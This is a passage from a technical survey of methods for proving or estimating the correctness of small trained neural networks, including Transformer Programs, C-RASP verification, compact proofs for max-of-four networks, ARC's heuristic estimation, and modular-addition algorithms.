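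This calculation assumes that every input is equally likely. A sampler that first picks a length at random, and then the values, draws long inputs less often. At least 36 of the 42 failures are seven values long, so such a sampler would be even more likely to miss them.

### Retraining on larger counts

Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that about 45% of the examples had large counts, including many that repeated a single value throughout. This supplied the missing label and more examples with the answer 6. They retrained the whole network from five random starting points, and all five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. Checking every input proves by cases that these networks are correct on this domain. The check ran on the networks themselves, so it covers the extracted Python only if the conversion is exact.

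The same approach worked much less well for sorting, which has a domain of 19,530 inputs. Ordinary training left an average of 11 failures per network. Adding examples with many repeated values fixed the failures that Lee and colleagues had targeted, but raised the average to about 48. After about 30 exploratory training runs, they had one network with no failures. The other four networks trained the same way had 1, 2, 4 and 68 failures.

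The exhaustive check shows that the best of the 30 networks is correct on all 19,530 inputs, however many of the others failed. If the networks had been tested only on a random sample, the best one might have passed by luck. Its success is still weak evidence of whether the training method is reliable.

### Searching for errors with a solver

The solver search uses existing software that translates a trained network's operations and weights into constraints. For each input length, the software fixes the allowed symbols and uses the Z3 solver to look for an input that produces a wrong answer. The translation might contain mistakes, so Lee and colleagues accept a counterexample only if the extracted Python program also gives a wrong answer when run on that input. Otherwise the software excludes the input and searches again. After twenty such attempts, the result counts as inconclusive.

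This rule protects against false alarms, but when the solver reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to run, so the rule can't show whether that report is wrong. The report is reliable only if the translation is accurate and the property checked captures the task. For frequency ranking, the property was weaker than the task. The program has to list the distinct values from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance, so [0, 1, 1, 2] should give [1, 0, 2]. The encoded property ignored the order of ties and would also have allowed [1, 2, 0]. Any violation of this property was a real error, but satisfying it wouldn't have proved the ranking correct.

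Lee and colleagues checked programs for nine tasks. The double histogram task is to count the distinct values that occur as often as a given one. The Dyck tasks, which use one or two types of bracket, are to classify a string after each bracket as balanced, incomplete or already invalid. "Addition with hints" puts a letter before each digit to mark its position. The table gives accuracy on sampled tests after the best training changes, first for single output symbols (tokens) and then for complete answers.

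| Task | Tokens right (%) | Complete answers right (%) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | No errors on up to 7 values |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | No errors on up to 6 values |
| Double histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | No errors on up to 7 values |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
| Dyck, one bracket type | 99.89 | 98.60 | Wrong on a string of 15 brackets |
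| Dyck, two bracket types | 99.54 | 96.50 | Wrong on a string of 15 brackets |
| Addition with hints | 97.84 | 84.22 | Gives 9 + 99 = 107 |
| Addition | 94.09 | 76.30 | Gives 19 + 22 = 31 |
| Frequency ranking | 86.18 | 57.60 | Wrong on a list of 2 values |

Earlier work on these programs reported token accuracy, which can make a poor program look good. Before the training changes, the addition program got 75% of tokens right but fewer than 3% of complete answers.

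The solver's running time grows quickly with input length. For double histogram, it took about 100 minutes to rule out errors at a total length of seven (six values and a start marker). At length eight it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. The solver has no obvious advantage over testing every input on a domain this small. There are only 46,656 lists of six values, so its 100 minutes come to about an eighth of a second per list.

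The clean result for double histogram therefore combines a solver's check of the translated network on short lists with a run of the Python code on the longest ones. Running the code on the 55,986 shorter lists as well would have removed the need to trust the translation. The result also covers only lists of up to seven values, while the training data included lists of eight, of which about 1.7 million are possible.

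### The network and the program extracted from it

One set of trained weights gives three things to check. The soft model still uses weighted mixtures of options, the discrete model uses a single option for each choice, and the extracted program is the Python code. Their answers can differ, so it matters which one a check covers, and Lee and colleagues evaluate them separately.

The most striking case is an addition network saved partway through training. As a soft model, it got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16%. The scoring rule for the Python program was slightly more lenient, so scoring can't explain the drop.

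The likely reason is that later components had adapted to the mixtures. Suppose a head reads one variable with weight 0.6 and another with weight 0.4. Extraction keeps the first and drops the second, so every later component receives a value it didn't get in training. The network can adjust as the temperature falls further, but its accuracy doesn't always recover. The same addition network ended its run at 56.12%. For double histogram, all five networks scored above 99.89% as soft models, but their final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. The 57.60% for frequency ranking in the table is also a soft model's score, so it is weak evidence about the Python program.

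Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as "functionally identical" to the network, a description that applies to the discrete model. If the converter has no bugs and saves the classifier's weights precisely enough, the way it works guarantees, without testing on inputs, that the program and the discrete model give the same outputs. Precision can matter because the highest scores can be close. On one input to a frequency ranking program, the top two differed by less than 0.005.

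Researchers who extract programs from less restricted transformers usually settle for measuring how often the program agrees with the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small networks built like the language model GPT-2. They prove that such a network can be translated exactly into a program if a rescaling step, called layer normalisation, can be replaced with a linear operation. But the exact program grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they prune it and replace learned parts with simple standard operations. They call the result faithful if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. On the histogram domain, a program could meet that standard and still disagree with the network on more than 33,000 inputs.

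Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, also restrict the network but aim for much shorter programs. They look for simple patterns in what each attention head does on a validation set and fit formulas to the recorded inputs and outputs of the other components. A fitted formula may be exactly right, but the fit alone doesn't prove it, so a proof about the short program wouldn't yet cover the network.

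### Readable code that nobody understands

For a discrete Transformer Program, mechanism agreement takes almost no work to establish, because the code lists the network's own steps. The difficulty is the number of steps. The two frequency ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have 2,145 and 2,022 lines of Python, and each has 96 learned components.

They traced both programs on the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], for which the correct output is [4, 3, 1]. The first program returns [4, 4, 1]. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s, and the classifier multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer. The table shows the effect on the second output position.

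| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the right answer would be narrowly ahead. The second program, which Lee and colleagues trained on more data with many ties, returns [4, 1, 1]. In that program, a correct count of the 3s lowers the score of answer 3 and raises the score of answer 1. These traces explain two errors but not how either program ranks values in general, and Lee and colleagues say they didn't recover the full algorithms.

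One of the retrained histogram programs is correct but works in a strange way. On seven copies of 4, it counts 7 at each position and then adds the seven counts to get 49. The count of 7 alone favours the answer 6, but with the 49 included, 7 outscores 6 by 67.8 to 54.4. Lee and colleagues wrote a histogram program by hand that needs only one layer, which counts the matches and looks up the label.

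Friedman and colleagues acknowledged this problem from the start. They described their learned programs as sometimes "complicated and non-intuitive", and found that a sorting program of about 300 lines used various heuristics. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the overall flow of information in their extracted programs too hard to follow.

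Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition is short enough to support a proof on paper, but it only approximates the network. A Transformer Program's code matches its network exactly, but for a task like frequency ranking nobody has found a short argument for why the code should work. The proof therefore has to come from enumeration or a solver, which limits it to small domains.

### Proofs for inputs of every length

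In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) prove programs correct for inputs of any length. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language designed to capture what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program reads a string one symbol at a time, counts how many positions so far meet some condition, compares the counts, and accepts or rejects the string. To recognise balanced brackets, a program counts opening and closing brackets and records a violation if the closing count is ever higher. It accepts the string if there was no violation and the final counts are equal. On the string [ ] ] [ it runs as follows.

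| Symbol read | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation so far | no | no | yes | yes |
| Accept if the string ends here | no | yes | no | no |

Each count depends only on its previous value and the current symbol, so the program behaves like a loop that runs once per symbol. Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use the tool Kind2 to check a property at every position of every possible input. Kind2 relies on SMT solvers but can reason by induction, as in a proof that uses a loop invariant, so it doesn't have to check each input length separately. The property is that the program accepts exactly the same strings as a second C-RASP program, which serves as the specification. A weaker version requires only that the program accept no strings outside those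 the specification accepts.

The verified programs come from a search procedure rather than a trained network. The search makes small random edits to a program until it fits a set of labelled strings. If Kind2 then finds a string on which the program and the specification differ, that string is added to the examples and the search resumes. For balanced brackets, the search alone produced a program that was right on 99.5% of held-out strings. With Kind2 checking the results, it took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds to reach a program that was proved equivalent to the specification.

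No method can settle every such question, because it is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program recognises even a trivial language. With a limit of 300 seconds, Jiang and colleagues found a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 languages. When they used labelled examples and the weaker property, they succeeded on 11.

A proof of equivalence also can't reveal a mistake in the specification. One of the languages, Majority, is supposed to contain the strings with at least as many a's as b's. The program printed for it in the paper's appendix accepts a string if the number of a's is at most the number of b's, so it rejects "aab". The mistake may only be in the printed version, but Kind2 would certify a program that matched that version.

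Lee and colleagues have proofs about trained networks for lists of at most seven values, while Jiang and colleagues have proofs that cover every length but don't involve a network. Work like Huang and colleagues' might eventually connect the two. They show that part of the language they use for extracted programs, with rounded arithmetic and some limits on the weights, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A tool like Kind2 could therefore in principle prove some extracted programs correct at every length. But if a program matches its network on 90% of inputs, proving the program correct would not prove that the network's answers are correct.

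## The largest of four numbers, proved in 102 ways

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn a reverse-engineered algorithm into a compact proof, one that needs less computation than an exhaustive check like the one that settled the modular addition case.

Gross and colleagues trained networks to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so the right answer for [20, 52, 50, 7] is 52. The domain has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. They chose four numbers because this was the longest input for which they could still run a network on the whole domain and compare. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the domain.

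On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs and wrong on about 13,000, so no proof can show that they are always right. Gross and colleagues therefore prove lower bounds on accuracy, for example that a particular network is right on at least 95% of all inputs.

### Attending to the largest number and copying it

Each network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It has no MLP, the component that did the multiplying in modular addition. It computes its answer at the last of the four positions.

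1. The head gives each of the four numbers a score. The score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in the number, and it hardly depends on the number's position or on which number comes last.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Each number therefore gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it, because e^1.236 is about 3.44.
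3. The head copies the numbers in proportion to their attention. Full attention on a number n would put the logit of answer n about 22 above a typical wrong answer's.
4. The answer with the highest logit is the output.

On the input [8, 7, 9, 2], the 9 gets 73% of the attention, the 8 gets 21%, the 7 gets 6% and the 2 gets almost none, so the output is 9.

A network that did exactly this would always be right. Any number other than the largest can appear at most three times, and each copy gets at most 0.29 times as much attention as the largest number. Three copies together get at most 0.87 times as much, so the largest number still gets the most. The margin is too small for inputs of five numbers, where the same scores would give four 8s together 1.16 times as much attention as a single 9.

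The trained networks only approximate this algorithm. The head doesn't reliably copy numbers up to about 6, which matters for the 2,401 inputs that contain nothing larger. Position slightly affects both attention and copying, and the last number also affects the logits without passing through the head. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. That supports their interpretation, but it doesn't yet bound the accuracy of the original network.

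### A computation and an argument about it

Every proof in the paper has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If C returns 0.95 for a network, it follows from Q that the network is right on at least 95% of the domain.

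C is a verifier and Q proves that it is sound, the arrangement McCarthy recommended for the four-colour theorem. The complete proof consists of Q and a record of every step C took. Q is much shorter than even the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

A mistaken interpretation can't make the theorem false. If a researcher designs C on the assumption that the head attends to the largest number, then runs it on a network that attends to the smallest, Q still holds, but C returns a low number. Understanding the network helps researchers choose a C that takes little compute and returns a high number. The same C and Q also work for any other network of the same design, so one argument is enough to prove 151 theorems. Researchers have since applied the framework to networks that do modular addition and networks that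 compose permutations.

Two extreme choices of C require no understanding of the network. One returns 0 for every network, which is sound but useless. The other runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and returns its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: this brute-force one, a "cubic" one, and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" one that takes less compute.

Q concerns exact real numbers, but C and the network both run in rounded arithmetic. A complete proof would therefore also need to bound the rounding error in C and how much rounding can change the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues left both bounds to future work, though they expect existing methods to suffice.

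### How 50 checks can cover 7,500 inputs

An ablation like the one Nanda and colleagues used shows the effect of one particular replacement. For a proof, C has to allow for whatever the unexplained part really does, without computing it. It therefore substitutes the value that would do the most damage, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the right answer still scores highest, it must also score highest in the real network. If it doesn't, C counts the input as wrong, although the network may well get it right.

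The cubic proof applies this idea to groups of inputs. The table shows how much larger the logit of 9 is than the logit of 8 on three inputs, for an idealised network that follows the four steps exactly.

| Input | Lead of answer 9 over answer 8 |
|---|---|
| [8, 8, 9, 2] | 5.8 |
| [8, 7, 9, 2] | 11.4 |
| [7, 7, 9, 2] | 18.8 |

The lead on the mixed input in the middle row falls between the leads on the two inputs that repeat a number. Gross and colleagues proved that this always happens, whatever the weights. Changing the 7 to an 8 never moves the lead in the same direction as changing the 8 to a 7. So if 9 beats every wrong answer on both inputs with a repeated number, it also beats them all on the mixed input, and there is no need to run the model on it.

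The saving grows with the size of the numbers. For example, when the largest number is a single 50 and the last number is 20, the 50 can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two can each hold any number from 0 to 49. That makes 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 inputs, but C only has to check the 50 cases in which those two positions hold the same number. If 45 of the 50 pass, the model is also right on every mixture of those 45 numbers, so C counts 3 × 45 × 45 = 6,075 inputs as right and the other 1,425 as wrong.

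Position matters slightly in the real networks, so C assumes the least favourable arrangement. A case then depends only on the largest number, the last number, the repeated number and how many copies of it there are. This gives 178,816 combinations, about one for every 94 inputs. The number of combinations grows with the cube of how many numbers are possible (here 64), hence the name.

The rest of the reduction in computation comes from how C handles each case. It multiplies out the network's matrices once to produce five tables, then looks up the entries it needs. Two tables hold the effects of number and position on attention, two hold their effects on copying, and the fifth holds the direct effect of the last number.

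The brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. The true accuracy is 99.92%, a difference of about 770,000 inputs per network. The network gets nearly all of these inputs right, but the proof can't show it.

Testing a random sample of 10,000 inputs would estimate the accuracy more tightly, to within about 0.06 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the cubic proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network can't be wrong, so it also gives a bound when inputs aren't uniformly random.

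Brute force is infeasible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, most of them on 5, 10 or 20 numbers from the same range. With 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average, while the true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

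### When worst cases add up

To use less than cubic compute, C has to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs do this using what Gross and colleagues learned about the weights. Attention hardly depends on the last number and falls steeply for smaller numbers, so C can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst copying behaviour in that group. It can also calculate the worst direct effect of the last number once and use that value everywhere.

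The best-known of these variants in the paper's main results takes about 2²¹ operations, or 2 million, and guarantees 70.2%.

Much of the loss arises because C chooses its worst cases separately, and they may be incompatible. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number y. The first term is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1. The second is within 1 of 10 when y is 0 and within 1 of 0 when y is 1. The lead is therefore always at least 9. But if C takes the lowest value of each term separately, it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 1 in the second, and gets 0 + (−1) = −1.

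One remedy is to move the average of the second term into the first before looking for the worst case. The first term is now 10 for both values of y, the remainder is at worst −1, and C gets the correct minimum of 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". Without it, the sub-cubic bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. C can use the trick only because someone noticed which parts of the network vary with which numbers.

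| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Attention reduced to one main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the rest | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |

The last two rows replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, in which bigger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so the approximation is very good, but the bound still depends heavily on how C limits what is left over. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct effect of the last number and used the cruder limit there, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.00034%, or about 57 of 16.8 million inputs. These are presumably the inputs that repeat one number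 from 7 to 63 four times, so which position gets the attention doesn't matter.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several matrices. The attention scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix by its main pattern before multiplying, which takes less computation than approximating the product. Each approximation left a small error, but in the worst case these errors combined into one orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

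A rough calculation shows how far the worst-case error can exceed the typical one. These networks represent each number as a list of 32 values, so when a list is multiplied by one of the inner matrices, each value in the result is a sum of 32 products. If each product contains an error of size e with a random sign, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about √32 × e, or 5.7e. If all the signs agree, it is 32e. After three such multiplications, the worst-case error has grown by a factor of 32,768 and the typical error by about 181.

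C could find the true error by multiplying out the matrices, but C is meant to avoid that computation. A proof that skips it would need a short reason why the errors don't all add in the same direction, and if they really are noise, there may be no such reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that this will often be true of larger networks, and they regard it as the main obstacle to compact proofs.

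### Whether a shorter proof shows more understanding

Gross and colleagues also propose using proofs to measure how well someone understands a network. They reason that a researcher who knows why the network works can write a proof that doesn't check every case, so a shorter proof of the same bound reflects more understanding.

To test this, they needed a separate measure of understanding, so they counted the numbers that a proof takes from the network without explaining them. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ inputs, so its count is 64⁵, or about a billion. The cubic proof's count is 12,800, the total number of entries in its five tables. Across the 102 strategies, proofs with lower unexplained dimensionality tend to be shorter.

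This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures are not independent. C uses most of its operations to go through the numbers that the proof leaves unexplained, so a proof with fewer unexplained numbers will nearly always be shorter.

Comparing proofs of the same length is more convincing. Some of the 151 networks have attention scores that follow the main pattern more closely, so the same interpretation is more accurate for them. The same strategy also gives these networks higher bounds. For one group of strategies, how well the pattern fits accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

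The parts of the proof that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten are informative too. They found no low-compute bound for the copying step that avoids multiplying out its matrices, and they also can't explain how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. However, they could replace the direct effect of the last number with its average and barely change the bound, which shows that this effect hardly depends on what the last number is.

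But proof length alone can't measure understanding. The shortest proof just returns 0, which takes no understanding. Across all 102 strategies, more understanding goes with worse bounds, because the proofs that rely on it most also compress the network most. Gross and colleagues point out that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

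Most of the saving comes from the cubic proof, which cuts the computation about four-million-fold and lowers the bound by under five percentage points. Its key step holds for any one-layer transformer without a hidden layer, whatever it has learned. Using the detailed findings about these particular weights cuts the computation by a further factor of about 16, but lowers the bound by 25 points.

A long proof is as valid as a short one. For judging how far to trust one of these networks, the brute-force result is better than a guarantee of 70% because it is exact. A short proof is better as an explanation, and it is the only kind available when there are too many possible inputs to run. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks, so on this task they mostly understood the networks first and used the proofs to test that understanding.

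### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper, argues that "the notion of proof is too strict". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why it works. Proving that something has no structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s, though hardly anyone doubts it.

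ARC proposes assuming that there is no structure unless someone points some out. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, our best guess is that one in ten is a 0. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. Its conclusion is open to revision, so if someone found a pattern in the digits, we would have to account for it in our estimate.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applies this to a network of the same design as those of Gross and colleagues, but its input is ten different numbers rather than four that may repeat. Wu estimates the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the right answer. For each possible right answer, the estimator works through the network in order.

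1. It works out how the attention scores are distributed over the inputs that have this answer, and summarises the distribution by the averages of ten equal-sized groups.
2. It combines the scores into shares of attention as if they were independent of one another.
3. It combines those shares with the copied values to get a distribution for each logit, again assuming independence.
4. It converts the logits into an average probability for the right answer.

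The estimator takes about three seconds and never runs an input through the network. It estimated the trained network's soft accuracy at 0.99992, and the true value is 0.99990. The cubic proof guaranteed an ordinary accuracy of 91.4% for networks that take ten numbers. The estimator gets closer because it treats the leftover errors as noise that mostly cancels, while a proof has to assume that they all lower the accuracy.

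The drawback is that the result can be too high. Wu made 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, and the estimates for those copies averaged about 2.5 percentage points above the true accuracy. A sound C never overstates the accuracy, though it may return a low number.

An estimate also doesn't identify any inputs on which the network must be right, and it lacks the confidence level that a random sample would provide. It depends on unproved assumptions of independence, which could fail for the networks that matter. A researcher at ARC writes that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance", but argues that any failure will have some structure that explains it, which a better estimator could use. That is a hope about future explanations, and it doesn't show that an estimate someone has to rely on today is accurate.

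### Counting surprise in bits

If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, we need another way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. We then add one bit for every yes-or-no fact about the network that the explanation relies on without giving a reason.

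ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. The table shows the total surprise as the explanation covers more of the circuit.

| What the explanation has pointed out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
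| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of surprise per input. An OR gate outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per input. The last row shows that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. The OR of a statement and its opposite is always true, so no surprise remains, and in this case the best explanation is also a proof.

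Training selects one set of weights out of a great many, and the size of this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than that number. By this standard, even a lookup table counts as a full explanation if the network has memorised its answers and no explanation has a lower total. Wu hadn't calculated the total for the estimator above, but strongly suspected that it would exceed this limit.

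### Competing with random sampling

ARC has since concentrated on a target that is easier to measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. This average could be the network's accuracy, if the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation roughly no longer than the list of weights, such that G satisfies two conditions when given the explanation and a tolerance ε.

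- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.

A random sample of 1/ε² inputs achieves the same on average. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to do as well as 10,000 random tests in about the time those tests take.

Without a further requirement, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and judges G by its average error over random contexts, because a short explanation can't contain the answers for all of them.

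G must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, G may use the network's structure but may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose G estimates from a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would have to answer 100/2ⁿ, because the tested outputs add up to 100 and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

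Sampling works well for an ordinary average, but ARC wants such estimators for failures that are too rare to turn up in a sample. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

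### A network with 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, to test how far this approach could go. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden units after each. The inputs are real numbers, so no one can test every possible input.

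The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, so its task is to identify the smaller one. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the difference between the two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can err only when the inputs are nearly equal. This analysis predicts about one error in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The total surprise is about 40 bits, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

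The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. A region-by-region check would already be too laborious to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimates roughly match those from sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network.

This approach failed on the third network, which has 432 parameters, 16 hidden units and ten input numbers. ARC could work out what five of the hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others track the largest number excluding some other recent input. These values help with the task. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the odd one out is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3%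 for the trained one.

But the handmade network has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units don't correspond to any of them. The other 11 units have denser connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and the errors in its approximations grow as it moves to more complex units. Sampling had already shown that the network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can't derive that figure from the weights as accurately as sampling estimates it with the same amount of computation, and said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

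Several readers took up the challenge. In the discussion *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one of them described four of the hidden units with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits the units' activity with an R² of 0.992, but its author called it far from a complete explanation. Another reader found that removing almost any unit badly damages the accuracy, and that the network seems to use different methods depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Someone asked for an estimate of the accuracy derived from the weights, but the reply offered only more analysis of the network's dynamics.

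There has been more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and several wide hidden layers. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the units' averages, how the units vary together and, if the computing budget allows, finer details. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width when the required accuracy is high enough.

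The assumption that there is no structure to find suits random weights, but training creates structure. These methods also break down as networks get deeper, and in June 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve them. The contest's first main phase used random networks with 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In *predicting a network without running*, the participant jamesrahenry reported in August that ordinary sampling was still the best method in that phase. ARC hopes to start from random networks and adapt the estimate after each step of training, but nobody appears to have published an estimate that competes with sampling for the 432-parameter network.

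## Modular addition without running every input

Nanda and colleagues ran their modular addition network on every pair of inputs to show that its hidden layer turns sines and cosines of the two inputs into sines and cosines of the sum. They couldn't explain how the layer does this. A compact proof needs an explanation derived from the weights. Researchers have since found much of that explanation for a slightly simpler network.

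The simpler network is a transformer whose attention heads give every position the same fixed weight. The heads can therefore only add the representations of a and b, so any other step must happen in the hidden layer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks don't use the clock algorithm.

### The midpoint of two points on a circle

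The clock algorithm adds the angles wa and wb of two points on a circle, where w is now 2πk/59. Zhong and colleagues found an algorithm that starts from the same two points but takes their midpoint. They named it "pizza" because the midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza.

1. The network averages the two points. The midpoint's coordinates are cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2), by the standard identities for sums of cosines and sines.
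2. The hidden layer doubles the angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)) and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output matrices turn these into a logit of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)) for each answer c, and add up the logits over the frequencies.

The doubling is necessary because the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, depending on the sign of cos(w(a − b)/2). The two sides are half a turn apart, and doubling makes that a full turn, so both give the same angle. Doubling also doesn't require multiplying a's coordinates by b's, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and a hidden layer can easily compute absolute values using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

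The logit in step 3 is the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor doesn't depend on c, and it is never zero because 59 is odd. The earlier proof for the clock allows any positive weights, so it also shows that the ideal pizza algorithm is correct on every pair.

But the factor can be very small. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, but at each frequency 118 of the 3,481 pairs are as close to opposite as possible. For those pairs the factor is about 0.027, so that frequency gives almost no signal.

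Using several frequencies largely solves this problem, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network's embedding, the network got 32.8% of pairs right. It got 91.4% with three circles and 100% with the full embedding. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. These figures come from all 59³ logits, so they depend on running every input.

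### Hidden units as rectangles

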